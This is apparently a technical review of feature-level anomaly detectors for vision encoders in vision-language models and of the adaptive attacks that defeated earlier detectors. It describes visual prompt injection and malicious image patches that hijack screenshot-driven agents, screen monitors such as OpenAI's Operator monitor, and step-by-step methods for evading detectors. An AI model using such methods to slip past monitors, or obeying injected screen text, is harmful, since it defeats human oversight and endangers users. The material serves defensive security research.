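# Can feature-level anomaly detectors in vision encoders withstand adaptive attackers?

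## Image attacks, vision encoders and feature detectors

A feature-level anomaly detector checks a neural network's internal activations as the network processes an input, and flags the input if they differ too much from those that ordinary inputs produce. Researchers first built these detectors for image classifiers, which assign labels to images. They now propose them for vision-language models (VLMs), language models that accept images as well as text, and especially for the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into vectors.

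The proposal matters more in practice now that VLMs operate computers. An agent built on a VLM receives a screenshot and decides where to click and what to type, so anyone who controls part of the screenshot may be able to control the agent. Anthropic warns in its documentation for the *Computer use tool*, which lets Claude models operate a desktop, that instructions on webpages or inside images might override the user's request. Anthropic has trained its models to resist this, and by default it also runs classifiers on the screenshots.

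### From screenshot to action

An agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request for a screenshot, and the surrounding application captures the screen, shrinks the image if it is too large and sends it back. The model then outputs an action, such as a left click at a certain pixel position, and the application carries it out. The loop repeats until the model outputs no more requests. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units (word fragments or small image regions) that a language model processes.

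The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes an open model with a typical design. The software first cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, called patches, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels gives 4,096 patches. The vision encoder, a transformer with 32 layers, represents each patch as a vector of 1,280 numbers and uses attention to add information from other patches to it. A projection layer then joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps them to a single vector of the width that the language model uses, which is 2,048 in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and 8,192 in the largest. That leaves 1,024 vectors for the example image, the figure that *VTCBench* (2025) also gives.

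The image's vectors then go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), and the model attends to image and text together as it generates its answer, which in an agent includes the next action. The user's request and the words on a webpage therefore reach the model as parts of one sequence.

Many vision encoders are based on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder learn together, so that a picture and its caption become vectors pointing in similar directions (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*). CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and choosing the closest. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model often used in experiments, joins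 a CLIP encoder directly to a language model, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes.

In some newer models, image features reach the language model by more than one route. Qwen3-VL adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, bypassing its usual input, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine released models that use some version of this design. A detector at the projection layer of such a model would miss part of what the language model receives.

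*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which work from screenshots alone, from browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page.

### Three kinds of image attack

A perturbation attack changes pixels slightly, within a set distance, so that the model misreads an image that looks unchanged to people. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the standard definition for classifiers: starting from a natural image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ that is close to x but receives a different label. "Close" can refer to the number of changed pixels, the ordinary Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker usually finds x′ by gradient descent on a sum of two terms,

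‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ falls as the network moves towards the answer the attacker wants, and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to the original. Against a VLM, a common aim is to make the encoder's vectors resemble those of some other picture. The encoder then has to compute a false description, one that fits the attacker's target and not the scene in front of the camera. Detector builders hope that this forced mismatch leaves a trace in the features.

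Patch attacks confine pixel changes to a region, such as an advertisement or a picture posted on a website, and often allow larger changes there. *MIP against Agent* (2025) introduced malicious image patches aimed at agents that rely on screenshots. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained patches, placed them on webpages they controlled and checked the whole chain, from the screenshot through the model's output to the command that the computer executed. In some successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then returned to the user's task. In the 896-pixel example, a square of 140 by 140 pixels supplies about 25 of the 1,024 vectors, and these must make the language model produce an exact, executable command whatever else is on the screen. A detector that averages its score over the whole image will dilute the evidence from such a patch about fortyfold.

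The third kind of attack uses readable text. In a typographic attack, the text misleads the model about what the image contains. Joseph and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP labels as a tiger after someone writes "tiger" on it. In a visual prompt injection, the image contains instructions, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For either attack to work, the encoder only has to represent the words correctly, as its developers trained it to do. The Qwen Team collected some 30 million images for text recognition alone when it built Qwen3-VL. The mistake comes later, when CLIP's comparison treats a written word as evidence about an object, or when the language model treats a sentence on a webpage as a request.

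This difference is the main reason to doubt that results on perturbations carry over to text. Ordinary screenshots are full of text, much of it instructions to click something. Zhang and colleagues built attack pages around pop-ups with messages about an expired session or a required security check. The malicious link is stored in the page's code and doesn't appear in the screenshot. Such a screenshot contains nothing visually abnormal. Some injections leave more for a detector to find, such as text too faint for people to notice or text that appears only after the software has shrunk the image.

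### What a feature detector computes

To build a feature detector, a developer picks one or more layers and records the activations h(x) that each image x produces there. A scoring rule s turns the activations into one number, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. The developer then scores a set of clean images and sets a threshold τ that only a small share α of them exceed. The detector flags any image with s(h(x)) > τ. With 1,000 clean images and α = 2%, the threshold lies just above the 980th score in ascending order, so the detector flags 20 of these images.

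Choosing a scoring rule often requires examples of attacks, but setting the threshold requires only clean images. These need to resemble the images the agent will process, because the false-alarm rate on holiday photographs is a poor guide to the rate on spreadsheets.

Some detectors score an input by estimating how probable its activations are, given those of clean images. Others pass the activations to a second network trained to tell attacks from clean inputs. Newer detectors first break the activations down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and then look at individual units. One of these, SAEgis, proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), counts how many of a chosen set of units are active.

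An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the basic version that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out, an encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(Ax + a),  x̂ = Bz + b.

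A and B are matrices of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of B is one dictionary entry, a direction in the space of activations. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many units, and is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ. The TopK variant drops this penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero.

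As a toy example, suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the dictionary has three units, with directions (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for the colour red and (0.6, 0.8) for printed letters. Three parts "stripes" plus four parts "red" rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ. Five parts "letters" do too, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), but with a penalty of only 5λ. The sparsity term therefore favours the explanation with one unit. A TopK encoder with k = 1 reaches the same result by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and keeping the 5.

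The same toy example shows a weakness an attacker could exploit. For the activation (3, 1.6), the three products are 3, 1.6 and 3.08, so the "letters" unit has the largest. For (3, 1.4), they are 3, 1.4 and 2.92, so "stripes" has the largest. This shift of 0.2 in one coordinate switches the "letters" unit off, which would change the output of a detector that monitors it. Experiments are needed to test whether an attacker can cause such a shift by changing pixels and still get the wanted behaviour from the model.

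Real dictionaries are far larger. The SAEs in SAEgis have 32,768 units, of which 64 may be active for each vector. Images also seem to need more active units than language does. Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 per image patch in SAEs trained on CLIP, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token for GPT-2, an early language model.

SAEs are appealing for detection because single units tend to correspond to things people can name, so an alarm could be traced to a recognisable concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this against human judgements and found that SAE units in models such as CLIP respond to single concepts much more consistently than the original neurons do. They also steered LLaVA's output by changing the units inside CLIP's encoder, which is evidence that the units affect the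 model's behaviour. Neither finding concerns robustness. The SAE training objective rewards faithful and sparse reconstruction of ordinary activations, and has no term for an attacker.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacks score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 gives 100% recall and a 25% false-positive rate, while a threshold of 6.5 gives 50% recall and no false positives.

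The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean image. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. In the example, the attack scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.875.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. If one clean image in ten scores above every attack and the rest score below every attack, AUROC is 0.9, yet no threshold catches any attack without also flagging a tenth of all clean images. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

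Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for an agent that takes a new screenshot every few seconds. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a monitor deployed with Operator, the company's browser agent, that checks the screen and pauses the agent when it suspects an injection. A few months later, OpenAI (2025) called it the primary layer of defence against that threat. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, a recall of 99%, and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. If errors on successive screens were independent, a task of 100 harmless screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the target for SAEgis, the chance would be 87%.

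Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are. OpenAI reports 90% precision on its test set. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

### What the attacker knows

All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner test every detector against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the model alone (an oblivious attack). The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

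Each attacker has a method to match. The perfect-knowledge attacker adds a term for the detector to the sum that gradient descent minimises. In its simplest form the objective becomes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(s(h(x′)) − τ, 0)),

and the added term vanishes once the score falls below the threshold. In practice the term often needs redesign before gradient descent makes progress on it, and Carlini and Wagner warn that an obvious but poor choice can make a weak detector look strong. The limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another.

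The three levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows about the detector. A detector that misses oblivious attacks will also fail against better-informed attackers, and one that withstands a competent attacker with access to all its parameters should also withstand an attacker without that access.

The ladder leaves out repeated attempts, which matter a good deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates white-box access, which includes internal states and gradients, from two kinds of black-box access, in which the attacker sends inputs and sees either the model's output probabilities or only its final output. The adaptive attacker in the web benchmark by Zhang and colleagues knows how the defence works and may query the defended agent up to ten times per page, but has no access to the weights. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic's Claude Opus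 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, single injection attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Why fixed attacks leave the question open

A claim that a feature detector withstands attacks should specify the type of attack, the attacker's access, and the false-positive rate. For example, a detector might flag 95% of perturbation attacks within a given distance of the original image, by attackers who have its weights, while flagging 1% of ordinary screenshots. The attacker has to evade the detector and still control the model, so even a beatable detector is of some use if doing both requires visibly damaging the image or making thousands of queries.

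Researchers have tested most published detectors more narrowly, by measuring recall on attacks made with existing methods. SAEgis, for instance, was tested on three attack methods that other researchers had already published. This recall is an average over images made without the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker studies the detector before choosing an image, so the relevant figure is recall on the worst images the attacker can find, which can be low even when the average is high.

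Attacks can succeed far more often when they adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with screenshots. SnapGuard, a detector that combines simple image statistics with a search for suspicious phrases, cut the success rate of fixed attack pages against a browser agent from 89.3% to 15.9%. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which the pages' plain borders happened to trigger. When a language model could revise the wording and background in response to SnapGuard's reports, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

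A defender can retrain on the new attacks, and this can be quick. OpenAI raised the recall of its Operator monitor from 79% to 99% within a day of a red-teaming session that found new injections. But retraining may also increase false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD, a detector that is itself a small VLM, on their fixed attack pages, the success rate of those pages fell to zero for both computer-use and browser-use agents. False alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and to 76.7% for browser-use agents. The harmless versions kept the design and changed only the message and the link, so the retrained detector had probably learned largely to flag pop-ups.

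## Hidden-layer detectors and how they were defeated, 2017 to 2020

Image classifiers went through this cycle of detection, adaptive attack and retraining first. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect perturbed images. They used two standard datasets, MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels). Three of the ten detectors score the classifier's hidden activations, as the detectors now proposed for vision encoders do.

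### Three ways to score a hidden layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to one layer of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier, attacked every training image with an existing method, and trained the second network to tell the activations of attacked images from those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 a middle layer usually worked best. Its features are already fairly abstract, but it still keeps the full spatial layout of the image. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the detector was more than 90% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. A detector trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones of the same kind, but one trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

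The density score in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), by Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, needs no attacked images. It assumes that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images and that a perturbation pushes an image out of it. If the classifier labels an attacked image "dog", the image's activations should then lie some way from those of real dogs. Let φ(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer, t the label that the classifier gives to x, and X_t the training images with that label. The score is

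KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the images xᵢ in X_t and σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. The detector flags x when the density is too low.

Suppose a class has two training images, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), and σ = 1. An input at (0.5, 0) gets a density of about 0.78, and one at (3, 0) gets about 0.009. The negative natural logarithms of these densities, which are higher for more suspicious inputs, are 0.25 and 4.69.

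The third detector came from an observation about principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions in data by how much the data vary along them. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to a late layer of a classifier for ordinary photographs. Attacked images looked like any others along the leading directions, but some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean along the last few hundred. A detector that used only these last directions was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li dropped it. The last directions hardly affect the classification, so an attacker who knew about the detector could erase the traces there with almost no effect on the attack.

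Their replacement treats the positions in a convolutional layer's output as a sample and summarises them by the average size of each PCA coefficient, the minimum and maximum, and the quartiles. A linear classifier at each layer uses these statistics to label the image clean or suspicious. A clean image passes immediately, while a suspicious one goes on to the next layer, so the detector flags only images that every classifier labels suspicious. The cascade was 90.7% accurate on one image classifier, VGG-16, and 83.4% on another, AlexNet. Li and Li also argued that their statistics give an attacker no usable gradient.

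### A stronger attack that ignores the detector

Carlini and Wagner began with an oblivious attack using their own method, which takes many steps. This attack was stronger than those most of the detectors had faced, since many of the original tests relied on quick methods, such as a single step in the direction of the gradient.

Their copy of Metzen's detector caught 99% of the simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Such a detector would be hardly usable even against attackers who didn't know about it.

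The first stage of Li and Li's cascade caught 62% of attacks on MNIST while flagging 37% of clean images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40%. Carlini and Wagner also report false-positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole cascade, but these deserve less weight because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does, whereas Li and Li's requires every stage to agree. Each added stage raises the false-positive rate under the first rule and lowers it under the second, though under the second it also causes the detector to miss more attacks. The first-stage results are poor whichever rule is used.

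Feinman's density score worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that for 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the attacked version had a higher density than the original, so the detector scored it as more normal. Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with 92.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images having a lower density than their originals. Both groups used attacks from the same family, but Feinman and colleagues chose a variant that changes few pixels by large amounts, while Carlini and Wagner minimised Euclidean distance. The networks also differed. Feinman's attacked images were on average 2.70 from their originals, compared with only 0.169 for Carlini and Wagner's on an undefended network. The low density that Feinman and colleagues attributed to attacked images in general was probably specific to one type of attack.

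A detector can also succeed because of a quirk in the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, one of the ten, applies PCA to the pixels themselves. As they had reported, attacked MNIST images had unusual weight on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the images. MNIST's makers centred each digit on a larger blank square, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of them. Ordinary attacks make these pixels slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, the difference disappeared. Carlini and Wagner also got attacked images past the detector on MNIST by restricting the perturbation to the leading components.

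Li and Li saw their own tail effect in a hidden layer and on photographs, so blank borders cannot explain it. But both cases involve directions that the classifier barely uses, so an attacker loses little by avoiding them.

### One objective for fooling both

For an attacker who knows the detector, Carlini and Wagner add a penalty for detection to the usual objective. With the density score, the sum to minimise becomes

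‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), with ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − ε, 0).

Only ℓ₂, which penalises low density, is specific to this detector. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the attacked image has a higher estimated density than half of them. In the two-image example with ε = 1, the penalty is 3.69 for the input at (3, 0) and zero for the input at (0.5, 0). Without the logarithm, the gradient would be almost zero far from the training images, because density shrinks exponentially with distance.

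They ran the attack in two phases, first finding an image that fools the classifier and then using it as the starting point for the full objective. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images. The attack worked on MNIST, but the average distortion (distance from the original image) rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. The attacker did not need the defender's data, because the attack succeeded at the same distortion with a density estimate built from a separate 5% of the training set.

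Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors that are themselves neural networks by merging the detector and the classifier into one network. The combined classifier has an extra label, "attacked", whose score is (D(x) + 1) times the highest ordinary score, where D(x) is positive if the detector would flag the image. If the highest ordinary score is 10, "attacked" scores 15 when D(x) = 0.5, so the network outputs "attacked", but only 5 when D(x) = −0.5, so it outputs the ordinary label. Any image that the combined network assigns to the attacker's chosen label therefore fools the original classifier and passes the detector, and the attacker can search for such an image directly with a standard attack.

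Metzen's detector failed completely under this attack. Adding the detector raised the average distortion from 0.169 to 0.227. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1/255. Hiding the detector's weights did not help much either. Attacks built on one copy of the detector fooled a second copy, trained on different data, 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion.

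Metzen and colleagues had already tried a joint attack that combined the classifier's loss and the detector's loss in a weighted sum. They reported that it brought the detector close to chance while keeping the classifier below 30% accuracy. They then trained a new detector on attacks recomputed at every step against its current weights, and this detector stayed above 70% accuracy. The test was mild, since the attacker could change each colour value by at most one step in 255. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy could also mean flagging 30% of the clean ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt only the detector trained on fixed attacks, which left open whether repeated retraining could eventually produce a robust detector.

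### The detector that nearly survived a bad attack

Feinman's paper proposed a second score based on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network. The detector runs the same image through the classifier many times, with different units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. They should vary more for attacked images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attacks.

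Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the merged-network method, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack did badly because no single constant c kept the terms of the objective in balance. The variation score depends on the network's output probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the search. They then dropped the score from the objective and searched instead for an image that gets the wrong label from each of a set of fixed thinned copies of the network, since the variation is low if all the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

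They call this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. It raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, though people still could not see the changes. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a 60% detection rate under an adaptive test, even though that rate was due to a weakness in the attack.

### The "odds" detector and 25 rounds of retraining

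New detectors kept appearing, including AmI, which relies on human-readable neurons. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduced another, a statistical test that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. The test is based on the premise that an attack overfits to the exact pixels of one image, so noise partly undoes it and the scores move back towards the true label.

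Write z_y(x) for the score of the predicted label y and z_i(x) for that of another label i. The detector estimates the average change in the gap between them,

Δ_i(x) = E[(z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)) − (z_i(x) − z_y(x))],

over random noise η. It standardises the result for each pair of labels and flags the image if the change for any label i exceeds a threshold.

A real photograph of a dog might score 12 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and average 11 and 2 under noise. The "cat" score minus the "dog" score moves from −10 to −9, a change of +1. A photograph of a cat, altered so that the classifier says "dog", might score 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", but average 9 and 10 under noise. The difference then moves from −4 to +1, a change of +5, which is large enough for the detector to flag the image. Roth and colleagues reported detecting 99% of images altered by a standard white-box attack on CIFAR-10,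 with a false-positive rate below 1%, and claimed that even an attacker who knows of the defence cannot evade it.

Two groups independently found nearly the same way to evade it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, split Δ into two parts: the classifier's confidence on the image itself, and how much its output changes under noise. Standard attacks each fail on one part, because those that maximise the classifier's error produce abnormal confidence, while those that minimise distortion stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily moves the image back across. An image that resembles a clean one in both confidence and response to noise should pass.

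To find such images, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced all of its scores. In the example, the altered cat would have to score 12 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", as the real dog does. The detector's claimed detection rate in this setting was 71.4%, by their account, but it caught 17% of these attacks. When they also matched the scores under noise, it caught none, and the attack still always fooled the classifier.

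Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built adversarial images that matched the average scores of a class instead of those of a single image. They then tested whether a trained detector could catch such attacks, replacing the statistical test with a small neural network that receives the classifier's ten scores for the image and its ten average scores under noise. When trained on ordinary attacks, the network caught up to 99.9% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, but no more than 1.6% of the matching attacks even at a 5% rate. When trained on matching attacks, it caught 62.7% of them. Adding the network's loss to the attack objective then reduced the detection rate to 1.7%.

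Next they repeated the exchange 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and then training it further on 1,000 of the new attacks and 1,000 clean images. The final detector was clearly better at recognising the original matching attack, catching 83.1%. Against a fresh attack aimed at the final detector itself, it caught only 2.9%, again with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, so attacked images raised fewer alarms than clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on fixed attack pages, false alarms increased, whereas here the experimenters held the false-alarm rate constant and the detector missed attacks instead.

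Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no detector of this kind can work, because clean and attacked scores are not fundamentally distinguishable. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested only a small detector, with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, on top of a classifier that never changed. A detector with access to every hidden layer has more information, and answering the general question requires an argument like the later theorem linking detection to robust classification. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that updating a small detector on top of a fixed encoder will protect it.

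### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues note that in 2017 almost no researchers tested their proposed defences against adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr's team selected thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and showed that every one was less robust than claimed. Only some of the thirteen are detectors; others try to classify perturbed images correctly. Twelve of the thirteen author teams replied and confirmed the results.

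One of the detectors applies two checks. The prediction must stay stable under noise, and a standard attack must be able to change it within a few steps, since adversarial images made to withstand noise tend to lie unusually far from any decision boundary. Its inventors had tested it with an adaptive attack whose objective summed four losses. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first loss would dominate the others, so they used a simpler attack. They created an image that the classifier got wrong with very high confidence, then moved it in a straight line back towards the original until it passed both checks. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

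They attribute such cases mostly to method. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, or added loss terms that gradient descent could not minimise together. Automated tools offer little help because many cannot be applied to detectors. The successful attacks used known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

Another of the thirteen defences, though not a detector, is relevant to sparse autoencoders because it replaces a classifier's usual activation function with the rule that a TopK autoencoder uses. Tiny changes to the input then switch units on and off, which was meant to protect the classifier by making the gradient useless for planning a larger change. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, and accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1%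 to 0%. For a version that had also trained on attacked images, it fell from 50% to 0.16%. Jumps in a detector's features are therefore weak evidence that an attacker cannot optimise against them. Li and Li's argument about missing gradients is weak evidence for the same reason, though Carlini and Wagner never had to test it because the oblivious attack was enough.

One defence kept some of its robustness under attack. It trains a separate detector for each class, using attacked images from the other classes throughout training. At a 5% false-positive rate, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of its two variants from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. They doubted that stronger attacks would lower these figures much further. Still, even 37% is below the robust accuracy of a classifier trained on attacked images without a detector.

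### Copying the features of a clean image

The method that defeated the odds detector has a more general form, which Tramèr and colleagues recommend for attacking many detectors. The attacker chooses a clean image x* and looks for an image x′, close to the original x, whose activations h(x′) at some hidden layer match h(x*). If the match is exact, then s(h(x′)) = s(h(x*)) for every scoring rule s, so the attacker doesn't need to know which rule the detector uses. The detector must accept x′ if it accepts x*, and the later layers must produce the same output for both images.

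Perturbation attacks on VLMs often try to make the encoder's output for the attacked image match its output for another image, even when there is no detector to evade. The closer the match, the harder the attack is to detect from that output. But the match is only approximate, and a detector may pick up the remaining difference. A detector can also read earlier layers, where the two images may still differ, which forces the attacker to match several layers at once. The attack also depends on the encoder's output being easy to manipulate. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier evidence that matching another image's scores is hard when the classifier has been trained on attacked images, and they leave open how well the odds detector would work on top of such a classifier.

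### The transport detector

A more recent design uses many layers. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so that x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m), and an image traces a path through activation space as it passes from block to block. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, reason that an attacked image starts near one class and ends up in another, so it must move differently from clean images at some point. For each block they record the average squared size of the correction and the cosine of its angle to a fixed vector. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked. They also propose training the residual network to move its training images as little as possible, which makes clean paths more alike and unusual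 ones easier to recognise.

On CIFAR-10, with this extra training, the detector was between 94% and almost 100% accurate on eight attacks when trained and tested on the same attack. When it was built on an ordinary classifier and trained only on the simplest attack, it was 85% to 96% accurate on the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the lowest accuracy was 73%.

Karkar and colleagues then attacked the detector in two ways, both starting from images that had fooled the classifier but not the detector. The first attack relies only on whether the detector raises an alarm, and is limited to 10,000 queries to the system. It got 6.8% of these images past the detector with the specially trained classifier, and 16.5% with an ordinary one. The second attack relies on knowledge of which features the detector uses. It searches for feature values that the random forest accepts,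 and then for an image that produces them. It succeeded for 14% of the images with the specially trained classifier. Since the detector had initially caught nearly all successful attacks, Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst.

An attack success rate of 14% is a much better result than those of the 2017 detectors, but Karkar and colleagues designed both of the attacks behind it, and they write that the second could probably be improved. Decision trees have no gradient, so they had to handle the forest separately from the classifier, and nothing guarantees that the feature values they found belong to any image near the original. Copying the features of a clean image would avoid this problem, because those values belong to a real image and the forest usually accepts them. The sizes and angles that the detector records all have gradients, so an attacker could optimize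 an image to match them. Karkar and colleagues did not try this attack. Even if the 14% rate is accurate, it would not stop an attacker who can choose among many pictures and who, if attempts succeed independently, needs about seven on average.

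## Attacks Meet Interpretability: a detector built on human-readable neurons

The detectors described so far score a network's activations or outputs without regard to what individual neurons respond to. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector that protects face recognition and is built around neurons people can interpret. AmI is the closest precedent for detectors based on sparse autoencoders, whose units also tend to have a recognisable meaning.

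Tao and colleagues argue that a network that identifies a face correctly relies mostly on features people can see, such as the eyes and nose. An adversarial perturbation barely changes these features. In their example, an attacked photograph of the actress Isla Fisher still looks like her, but the network identifies it as the actor A.J. Buckley. They infer that the wrong answer must come from other neurons, which don't respond to any feature people could name. If so, amplifying the neurons that respond to visible features and damping the rest should preserve a correct answer but change a wrong one.

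This conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a perturbation might directly change the activity of the neurons that respond to noses without changing the nose in the picture.

### Finding the neurons for eyes, nose and mouth

AmI uses four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. Software outlines these parts in a photograph and people label them. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses into a base face and kept the neurons in each layer whose activations changed by more than the layer's median. They then pasted the base nose into other faces and kept the neurons whose activations differed from those for the base image by no more than the median. Neurons that passed both tests are the "witnesses" for the nose. Ten training images were enough to find them.

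Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D. Swapping the nose changes their activations by 5, 4, 1 and 0, so A and B exceed the median of 2.5. Keeping the nose and swapping the rest of the face changes them by 1, 6, 0 and 7, so A and C stay below the median of 3.5. Only A passes both tests. B responds to both the nose and the rest of the face, and C hardly responds to either.

In VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, this procedure found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute in any layer, where layers ranged from 64 to 4,096 neurons. The witnesses carry the information their labels suggest. A small classifier that used only the witnesses was 93.5% to 99% accurate at detecting whether an attribute was present in test images from one dataset, compared with 83% to 95.5% for a classifier that used the network's summary layer.

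### Two networks that should agree

AmI next makes a second copy of the network, with no further training, in which it rescales each activation v:

witnesses: v′ = (ε + 1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v,
other neurons: v′ = exp(−(v − μ)/(ασ)) · v.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the layer, and min is their lowest value. The second rule applies only to neurons with activations above μ. Tao and colleagues set α = 100, β = 60 and ε = 1.15, which makes the changes small. A witness's activation grows by 20% if it is three standard deviations above the minimum, and another neuron's activation shrinks by 3% if it is three standard deviations above the mean. In the pooling layers, AmI also trims the edges of the other neurons' feature maps and stretches the rest back to full size. It flags an image if the two networks name different people.

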